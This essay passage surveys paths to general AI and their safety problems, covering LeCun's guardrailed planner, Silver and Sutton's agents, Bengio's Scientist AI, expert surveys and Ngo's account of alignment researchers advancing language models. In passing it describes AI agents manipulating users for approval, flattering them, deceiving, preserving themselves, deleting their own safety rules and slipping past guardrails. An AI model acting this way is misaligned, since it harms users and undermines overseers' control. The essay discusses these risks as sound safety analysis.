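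Byrnes's biggest worry about the plan is that these drives may make people decent only when nobody is too powerful. People follow norms partly because others might catch and shame them, and a superintelligence would have little reason to fear that. As a counterargument, Byrnes notes that some people behave well because of how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character. But these people have usually also grown up among real people who could judge them. In December 2025 Byrnes thought that this plan and his main alternative, giving an AI particular desires directly, both had severe, possibly unsolvable problems. By July 2026 he tentatively favoured building a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that would help decide what to do next.

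Another objection is that developers may never need brain-like AI. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* was prompted by the interviewer's surprise that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become so capable while remaining friendly. Byrnes had conceded in December that language models had not yet plateaued, and they have improved since.

Byrnes replies, reasonably, that safety researchers should prepare for several methods and that few are preparing for brain-like AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that language models have an 80 percent chance of becoming general AI and 1,000 safety researchers, while brain-like AI has a 10 percent chance and 10 researchers. If the value of one more researcher is the probability divided by the number already at work, it is 0.0008 for language models and 0.01 for brain-like AI, or 12.5 times as much. The argument assumes that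 people can make progress without a system to study. Byrnes found alignment much slower work than neuroscience, partly because there is no brain-like AI yet to experiment on.

### World models with built-in objectives

Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, also doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed an AI that learns how the world works largely by observing it, for example through video. It would predict an abstract description of what happens next, so it could predict that a car will turn without predicting how every leaf beside the road will move.

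The AI would use these predictions to plan. If *s* is a state of the world, *a* an action and *f* the learned world model, then

*s*(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

and the AI looks for the actions that give the lowest total cost, Σ *C*(*s*(*t*)). Designers write one part of *C*, which LeCun calls the intrinsic cost. The other part comes from a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

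The main safety problem is therefore writing the right costs. LeCun proposes adding guardrails, costs that rule out harmful plans whatever task the user sets. He considers this safer than a language model, which can produce an answer one token at a time without checking where it leads. His design resembles Weld and Etzioni's planner, but its conditions are harder to check because a guardrail against injuring people would have to recognise an injury in the abstract descriptions of a learned world model.

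LeCun's 2022 paper also suggested giving a machine empathy through a cost function that falls when it perceives joy in people nearby. This is similar to Hibbard's 2001 proposal, and in both cases the machine might mistake something else for joy.

Planning makes such mistakes more dangerous, because a planner looks for the highest-scoring plan. Suppose a guardrail catches 99 percent of harmful plans, and the planner considers 100 harmful plans that would each do the task better than any safe one. If the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and the planner would then choose a harmful plan. A guardrail that looks reliable on ordinary plans can therefore fail often against a capable planner.

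In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes called LeCun's analysis of these costs "cursory and flawed", but credited LeCun with having a proposal at all, unlike most researchers in the area. Byrnes's *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) describes a more specific problem, which is that an AI's critic has not learned to take into account any part of the reward or cost that the AI has never experienced. A robot that has never hurt anyone might delete the rule against hurting people because its critic predicts no loss from doing so.

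LeCun's design partly avoids this, because the planner applies the intrinsic costs directly to the states it predicts. The planner can reject a plan to hurt someone even if it has never hurt anyone. But deleting the rule against hurting people hurts nobody at that moment, so the designers would need another cost to protect the rule.

### Agents that learn from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicted that a new generation of agents would surpass people by learning mostly from their own actions. Silver had led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton had written "The Bitter Lesson". *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) links their argument to AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

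Silver and Sutton wanted agents to learn continuously over months or years and to receive rewards based on the effects of their actions. If a person scores a plan before anyone tries it, she may reject a good idea because she doesn't understand it. That would limit the agent to ideas that people can already recognise as good.

The central safety problem is again the choice of reward, and Silver and Sutton proposed letting users adjust it. A health assistant's reward could combine measurements such as heart rate and hours of sleep, and a tutor's could include exam results. A neural network would set the weight of each measurement based on whether the user is satisfied. For example, if the reward is *w₁* × sleep + *w₂* × exercise and the user complains of exhaustion, the system could raise *w₁*. They argued that such corrections could stop a paperclip maker long before it used up the Earth's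 resources. They also thought that the need for real-world trials would slow AI progress, since a drug trial takes time however intelligent its designer is.

This remedy works only if people notice the problem and the agent lets them correct it. An agent that maximises its present reward, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, has no reason to welcome complaints, because they will change that reward. If it maximises the user's satisfaction instead, it has a reason to manipulate her. Byrnes's extreme example is an AI that kidnaps a supervisor's children to make her keep pressing an "approve" button. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a mild real example, though it wasn't planning months ahead.

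Silver and Sutton acknowledged that people would have fewer chances to intervene with agents that act on their own for long periods. They also expected agents to find ways of thinking more efficient than human language, and admitted that this could make the agents harder to interpret. Developers would then lose the readable reasoning that researchers such as Korbak and colleagues want to preserve.

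By July 2026 Silver had a company called Ineffable Intelligence and Sutton had Oak Lab. Byrnes listed both, along with LeCun's AMI Labs, among projects trying to build general AI through RL or planning. Language model companies have meanwhile adopted part of Silver and Sutton's idea by training reasoning models on the results of their own attempts. These models still start from human text, and their training usually stops before customers use them.

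### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, had a different reason for his proposal, which was safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues observed that the leading companies were concentrating on agents. They did not claim that this would change by itself, but argued that people should develop a non-agentic system, called Scientist AI, because it would be safer.

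For Bengio and his colleagues, the main problem is agency. A system that pursues goals in the world may deceive people or try to preserve itself, and they cited experiments in which AI agents had done so. Scientist AI would only explain observations and answer questions. One component would propose theories that fit the data, and another would use them to calculate probabilities. The probability that an action *a* causes harm, given the data *D*, is

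P(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) · P(harm | *a*, *T*)

where the sum covers every theory *T*. Unlike AIXI, which uses a similar average to choose its actions, Scientist AI would stop at the probability.

Suppose one theory has a 90 percent chance of being right, and under it an action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster. A rival theory has a 10 percent chance of being right, and under it the risk is 30 percent. A system that used only the likelier theory would report a risk of 0.1 percent. Weighting each risk by its theory's probability gives 0.09 + 3, or about 3 percent. A guardrail that used this weighted average to block any of an AI agent's actions with a risk above 1 percent would block this one.

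Such a guardrail would be useful even if companies kept building agents, but it would have to understand the agent's plans well enough to predict their results. It would also need a definition of harm, and a low limit on the chance of harm could block worthwhile actions such as risky surgery.

People could also turn a good predictor into an agent, even if the predictor has no goals of its own. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, feed back the result and repeat. Gwern Branwen's argument about tools suggests companies would have a commercial reason to write that program. Byrnes thinks hard problems such as reaching the Moon need explicit long-term goals and planning, so he expects developers to keep working until their systems have both. He was writing about RL, but if he is right, Scientist AI will either be less capable than agents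 or depend on people to do the planning.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop Scientist AI. Unlike a company that sells agents, LawZero doesn't have to make money by replacing human workers. It still needs other organisations to use the system, because a safe predictor in one laboratory doesn't restrain an agent in another.

### Forecasting a method and choosing one

Bengio's proposal needs different evidence from a forecast like Byrnes's. If language models become general AI first, Byrnes will have been wrong about the route, and much of his work may not apply. That outcome would not prove Bengio wrong, but it would mean he had failed to persuade enough people, unless the companies had at least adopted his guardrail. Like MIRI's search for a replacement for gradient descent and the hope that brain emulation could come before designed AI, his proposal depends on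 a safer method overtaking a more productive one, or at least keeping up with it.

The reasons Shah and colleagues gave for expecting the current paradigm to continue are also obstacles to such plans. Money, equipment and expertise go to whatever already works, whether or not it is safe. A proposal that fits into existing systems may therefore reduce risk more than a safer one that has to replace them. In an invented example, AI agents carry a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and a complete switch to Scientist AI would cut it to 10 percent. If a campaign for the switch has a 5 percent chance of success, it lowers the expected risk by 0.05 × 40, or 2 percentage points. A guardrail that cuts the risk only to 40 percent but has a 40 percent chance of adoption lowers it by 0.4 × 10, or 4 points.

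Unlike LeCun, Silver and Sutton, who want to build the systems they expect, Byrnes is preparing for a method he wishes people would leave alone, so he has to separate forecasting from choosing. He compares pursuing this method to space travel, in which people sit on top of a thousand tons of burning fuel and can still decide to go, but only after they understand what could kill them. He wants researchers to stop making RL and planning systems more powerful until somebody has a much better way to make them friendly. His list of projects doing the opposite includes his employer, Astera.

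## Surveys, paper counts and the direction of influence

Byrnes and LeCun doubt that language models will become general AI, and AI experts as a whole have never agreed on which method will produce it. Surveys between 2009 and 2025 show how much their answers varied, and counts of conference papers show what safety researchers worked on. In 2026, several safety researchers argued about whether their own field had helped make language models the leading approach.

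### What experts expected

In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, and published the results in 2011. Most respondents favoured a design that combined several techniques over one built around a single technique. They also doubted that a large increase in funding would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches. AI companies later spent enormous sums on one approach, with better results than these answers would suggest. But the sample was tiny and came from a specialised conference, and Ben Goertzel was building a combined design himself.

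Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed a larger group in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people, and 170 replied. In one question, they asked respondents to choose from a list any number of research approaches that might contribute the most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Cognitive science came first with 48 percent. Integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms taken from neuroscience each got 42 percent, neural networks 40, faster hardware 37 and large data sets 36. About a third chose the option for methods that nobody yet knew.

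More than a third of respondents picked each of three ingredients that today's language models combine: neural networks, fast hardware and large data sets. But the list had no option for a network that learns by predicting text, and a respondent who ticked six boxes had hardly predicted a particular route. This survey was the closest of the three to a poll of safety researchers, because one group of respondents came partly from a conference on the impacts and risks of general AI. Nearly half of that group chose brain emulation.

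In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a panel report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general AI. A month later, Shah and colleagues published DeepMind's safety plan, which assumes that the current paradigm will continue.

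The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A respondent who took "current approaches" to mean larger models trained on more text could answer "unlikely" and still expect success from RL on language models, which Shah and colleagues count as part of the current paradigm. If the majority meant something broader and is right, much of today's safety research is aimed at the wrong kind of system.

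The earlier surveys also make the wrong guesses of the 2000s and 2010s easier to excuse, because a safety researcher who consulted the experts in 2013 would have found no consensus.

### What conferences accepted

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover AI ethics. Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether safety research deals with racial harm, and they found that none of its 2,182 papers names Black communities in the title or abstract. Their data also show how the topics of safety research changed. Multiplying their percentages by the yearly totals gives these approximate numbers of papers:

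| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| *Share of safety papers:* | | |
| Understanding how models work | 19 (56%) | 417 (33%) |
| Attacking, testing or restricting models | 6 (18%) | 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |

The number of papers on agent foundations, MIRI's old subject, hardly changed over the six years. The conferences accepted 37 in total, or about six a year. But the rest of the field grew so much that agent foundations fell from more than a sixth of the field to almost nothing. To keep its share, it would have needed about 226 papers in 2025.

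Agent foundations did lose ground compared with AI research in general, falling from about 9 in every 10,000 accepted papers in 2020 to about 4 in 2025, because the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025. Its 2020 share of safety papers is also unreliable. There were only 34 safety papers that year, so each one accounted for almost 3 percentage points, and Silva and Oduro warn that shares from years with fewer than 50 papers are unstable.

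Most of the newer papers are about language models. The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT made such models familiar. Much of the growth came from alignment training and from red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. This fits the idea that researchers follow the method that is succeeding. But governments and funders also became more interested in safety in 2023, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

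The definition of safety also affects the result. Silva and Oduro took their 19 safety topics from recent research agendas, including two from 2025. The topics don't include side effects, safe exploration or interruptibility, which were central to the RL agenda of 2016. A 2020 paper on side effects would have had to fit under another topic, or it might not have counted as safety research.

Of 1,882 papers that an earlier study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had labelled as safety, the new classification put only 27 percent in the safety class, with 31 percent under reliability and 32 percent under general machine learning. The last group included work on conservative reinforcement learning (RL), which tries to keep agents away from actions whose results they can't predict well, so its count of safety papers probably misses part of the older RL agenda.

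The rules also classify similar work differently depending on the system it studies. A paper on defending an image classifier against attack counts as reliability research, but one on defending a language model counts as safety research. A researcher who moved from images to language models could therefore have added to the growth of safety research without changing methods.

A language model classified the papers using only their titles and abstracts. It first sorted them into four classes, keeping doubtful cases as safety or ethics. A second model from the same developer then checked whether safety was at least one of each paper's main goals, which left 2,182 of 3,172 candidates. When Silva and Oduro repeated the work on samples with a model from another company, the new labels matched the original ones for 98 percent of papers in the first step, 85 percent in the second, and 85 percent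 for the group of topics. That is enough agreement to establish that safety research grew enormously, but not to show whether a topic with only six or eight papers, such as agent foundations, grew or shrank.

The count also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. It includes only 14 papers on scheming and deception, and only 2 on control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its developers. METR and the AI companies published much of their work on these subjects in their own reports. Researchers in agent foundations often publish on forums or through their institutes, so the count misses much of their work too.

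In 2022 Jan Kirchner and colleagues analysed a collection of alignment research that included forum posts as well as papers. They sorted the research into five groups, one of which they called alignment foundations, and concluded that the field was growing quickly in several directions at once. Their collection predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether writing on foundations kept pace after ChatGPT's release.

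### Safety concepts in machine learning

Safety researchers also influenced the people who build AI, though with difficulty at first. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, recalls that machine learning researchers had trouble understanding the safety field's concepts. Even the idea of giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language confused them, because designers were supposed to specify an agent's goal through its reward function. Situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its situation, also made little sense to them.

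Language models made both ideas useful. Ngo concludes that the safety field's concepts described these models better than older concepts did, and that machine learning researchers adopted the safety field's concepts without quite noticing the change. He also thinks a talk on situational awareness by Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher, helped persuade Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI to work on alignment.

If Ngo is right, some safety concepts survived a change of method better than the concepts of mainstream researchers did. But the reward function is still relevant. OpenAI taught its models to follow instructions partly by training them on a reward learned from people's judgements, so a goal stated in words and a goal set by a reward now exist in the same system.

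Ngo regrets the effort he and others spent translating their ideas for machine learning researchers. One result was the term "goal misgeneralization", for cases like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. He thinks the term misses the harder problem that nobody has a clear definition of correct generalisation. In his view, safety researchers should have developed such ideas further before trying to make them acceptable to the mainstream.

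### Safety researchers as builders

Ngo made a stronger claim in *What just happened?* (August 2026). He argued that people who worked under the name of alignment did much to build language models and chatbots, and that the term "alignment research" lost most of its meaning as a result. He worked at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, so he witnessed some of these events, but he relies on other people's accounts for many of them.

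Dario Amodei led the push at OpenAI to scale up GPT-1 into GPT-2 and GPT-3, arguing in part that stronger models would help alignment research. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, he told her in 2019 that OpenAI wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on", one capable of a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo believes that Geoffrey Irving supported this plan and Paul Christiano opposed it inside the company. Christiano later told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

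OpenAI's safety researchers also developed RLHF, which used human judgements to train a text predictor to act as an assistant. In 2021 several people who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, a model that could search the web. John Schulman, who led the project, suggested that a model would be more honest if it could look up information. A researcher close to the work said ChatGPT was basically "WebGPT minus the Web". A commenter who had been on OpenAI's RL team replied to Ngo that he had argued against the honesty rationale at the time.

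DeepMind is the clearest case of a change in method. Its leaders had paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Irving then moved there from OpenAI. He warned his new colleagues that they were falling behind, according to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected RLHF to be too simple to work, but later concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

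Anthropic's first paper described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to study alignment directly. *What just happened?* points out that the researchers first had to create such an assistant, so a project in alignment was also an early step towards Claude. Anthropic's later work used AI systems to supply more of the feedback. Ngo complains that RLHF was supposed to prepare the way for better methods of oversight, but that these have mostly failed to arrive.

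Ngo also remembers people arguing that language models were a safer route to general AI than DeepMind's RL, so speeding them up would be good for safety. If this argument changed what companies built, safety researchers did help choose the winning method. But he doesn't remember who first made it, and the DeepMind episode does not show that it mattered there. In Mallaby's account, Irving told his colleagues that OpenAI was ahead and that text contains the knowledge of people with experience of the world. Those are reasons to expect language models to be capable. Hao's report about Amodei is better evidence of a safety motive, though it concerns the value of having strong models to study and does not compare them with RL agents.

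Ngo suspects that the argument was insincere, because people who feared RL should not have pioneered RLHF, but this inference is weak. A person can reasonably fear an agent that learns from scratch to pursue distant goals and still use a little RL to make a language model follow instructions. Christiano had already distinguished short-horizon from long-horizon RL in his 2018 forecasts, and InstructGPT needed little RL compared with its pretraining.

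### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Ngo quotes two arguments from a retrospective in which Christiano defends his work on RLHF. One is that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT, which Christiano thinks would have had much the same effect if it had only learned to imitate good conversations.

Ngo answers that human judges preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one with more than a hundred times as many parameters. He assumes the larger model had learned from good examples, as Christiano imagined. But the published result compares the small model with the original GPT-3, which had no such training, so it does not test Christiano's claim. Beth Barnes also suggested that the result exaggerates the benefit, because RLHF had trained the model to please the same group of judges. Ngo later accepted that this might greatly reduce the hundredfold advantage. His other example is an early version of Microsoft's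 Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF and behaved erratically. This is suggestive, but the chatbot may have differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

Christiano's other argument is about overhang, safety researchers' term for a stock of unused resources that would allow sudden progress later. He wrote that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI systems for longer, and change would then come more abruptly. *What just happened?* replies that progress takes time, so an earlier start usually means more progress by any later date. Ngo also noticed that safety researchers used the same excuse for speeding up many inputs, including algorithms, investment and public understanding. In each case they assumed that something else would limit progress later, and eventually few limits remained. Hardware supply was the strongest remaining limit, but AI has since attracted so much investment that Ngo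 doubts this limit too.

One commenter thought Ngo had misread the argument. In the commenter's view, its supporters had always accepted that an earlier start would bring dangerous AI sooner. They hoped that less hardware would exist when systems became dangerous, so development would then be slower and researchers would have longer to study those systems.

The argument depends on how much hardware developers have when the first worrying systems appear, as an invented example shows. Suppose developers need 100 units of computing to get from those systems to truly dangerous ones. If they reach the first stage in 2028 and have 10 units a month, they need ten months. If they reach it in 2030 with four times the hardware, they need two and a half. The earlier start takes away two years of preparation but gives researchers seven and a half more months with worrying systems before truly dangerous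 ones arrive. However, if early success attracts enough money to quadruple the hardware by 2028, researchers lose the two years without gaining the extra months. The commenter acknowledged that such investment could undermine the argument. ChatGPT did attract a great deal of money, so the unfavourable case is hard to dismiss.

Some evidence suggests that RLHF looked reasonable at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a severe critic of Christiano's approach, praised a follow-up paper that used the method to train models to summarise text. He was pleased that its authors expected the learned reward to become unreliable if optimised too hard and had measured when this happened. Ngo called this surprising evidence, and it moved him slightly towards thinking that RLHF was a sensible bet that turned out badly, rather than one whose bad result was predictable.

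### What would have happened otherwise

Several commenters objected that language models would have arrived without safety researchers, because Google, Facebook, Nvidia and many universities would have continued their own AI research. One commenter estimated that the safety community had brought progress forward by 24 to 48 months at most. Ngo agrees that OpenAI was not indispensable, and he criticises Hao for suggesting that only OpenAI could have produced such large models.

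Google's LaMDA is some evidence for the objection. Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT was released. But Google did not release it to the public at the time, so the example shows that another company could build a chatbot, but not when that company would have started a commercial race.

Ngo's best answer is that "someone else will do it" was partly circular. People at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic who cared about safety could each justify their work by pointing to the other companies, where people with similar concerns were building similar chatbots. If they had all refused, the result might have been quite different than if only one had. So even if one person was right to think they had little influence, that doesn't show how much the group had.

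People did sometimes hold back. Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, but OpenAI then released ChatGPT. He also says that Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason in writing, more than a year before it became widely known, and avoided publicising it. Someone who had urged the research group EleutherAI to keep quiet about the same technique was unsure whether this had made any difference. These cases suggest that restraint by a few people achieves little when others continue, but they are weak evidence about what a whole field could have achieved by holding back.

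Cases of restraint are also easy to miss. In early 2023, Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed ways to make language models better at reasoning and at acting as agents, but decided not to publish them and continued with more theoretical work. For a time, the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A history based on influential papers and products will include few groups like this one, so it may exaggerate how willing safety researchers were to advance AI.

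Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, saw that Ngo's challenge applied to him, because he followed much the same policy as Christiano. He agreed that he should change it if it had made things worse, but he wanted a more careful account of the benefits. He argued that today's models could have been more willing to cause havoc and could have lacked readable reasoning. He thought language models were safer than the likely alternatives. He also thought studying RLHF first was good science, because researchers need to understand a simple method before they can tell whether a complicated one adds anything.

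Ngo answered that many of the good outcomes were luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. For the same reason, he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. His main complaint is that people relied on arguments that were too uncertain to check and happened to favour prestigious, well-paid work. This is a fair criticism of their reasoning, but it doesn't show that their conclusions were false. Confident claims that they did harm also rest on arguments too uncertain to check.

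Ngo had to correct his own account at least once. He had criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back the paper on scaling laws, but withdrew the criticism after commenters pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

Documents from 2018 to 2021 could answer some of the remaining questions. Amodei's unpublished memo, the internal proposals for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the case Irving made at DeepMind would show which reasons people gave before they knew the results. A decision to fund language models over RL agents explicitly because the language models seemed safer would be the strongest support for Ngo. Records from the people who controlled the budgets would matter most, since researchers may have offered safety arguments for projects that their employers wanted for other reasons.

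An experiment could test Christiano's claim about ChatGPT. Developers could take one pretrained model, train one copy only on good conversations and another on the same conversations and then with RLHF, and let people who had not supplied training judgements use both. If users liked the copies equally, RLHF probably mattered little to ChatGPT's success. If they strongly preferred the RLHF version, Ngo's case would be stronger, though the experiment could not show how soon another company would have discovered the method.
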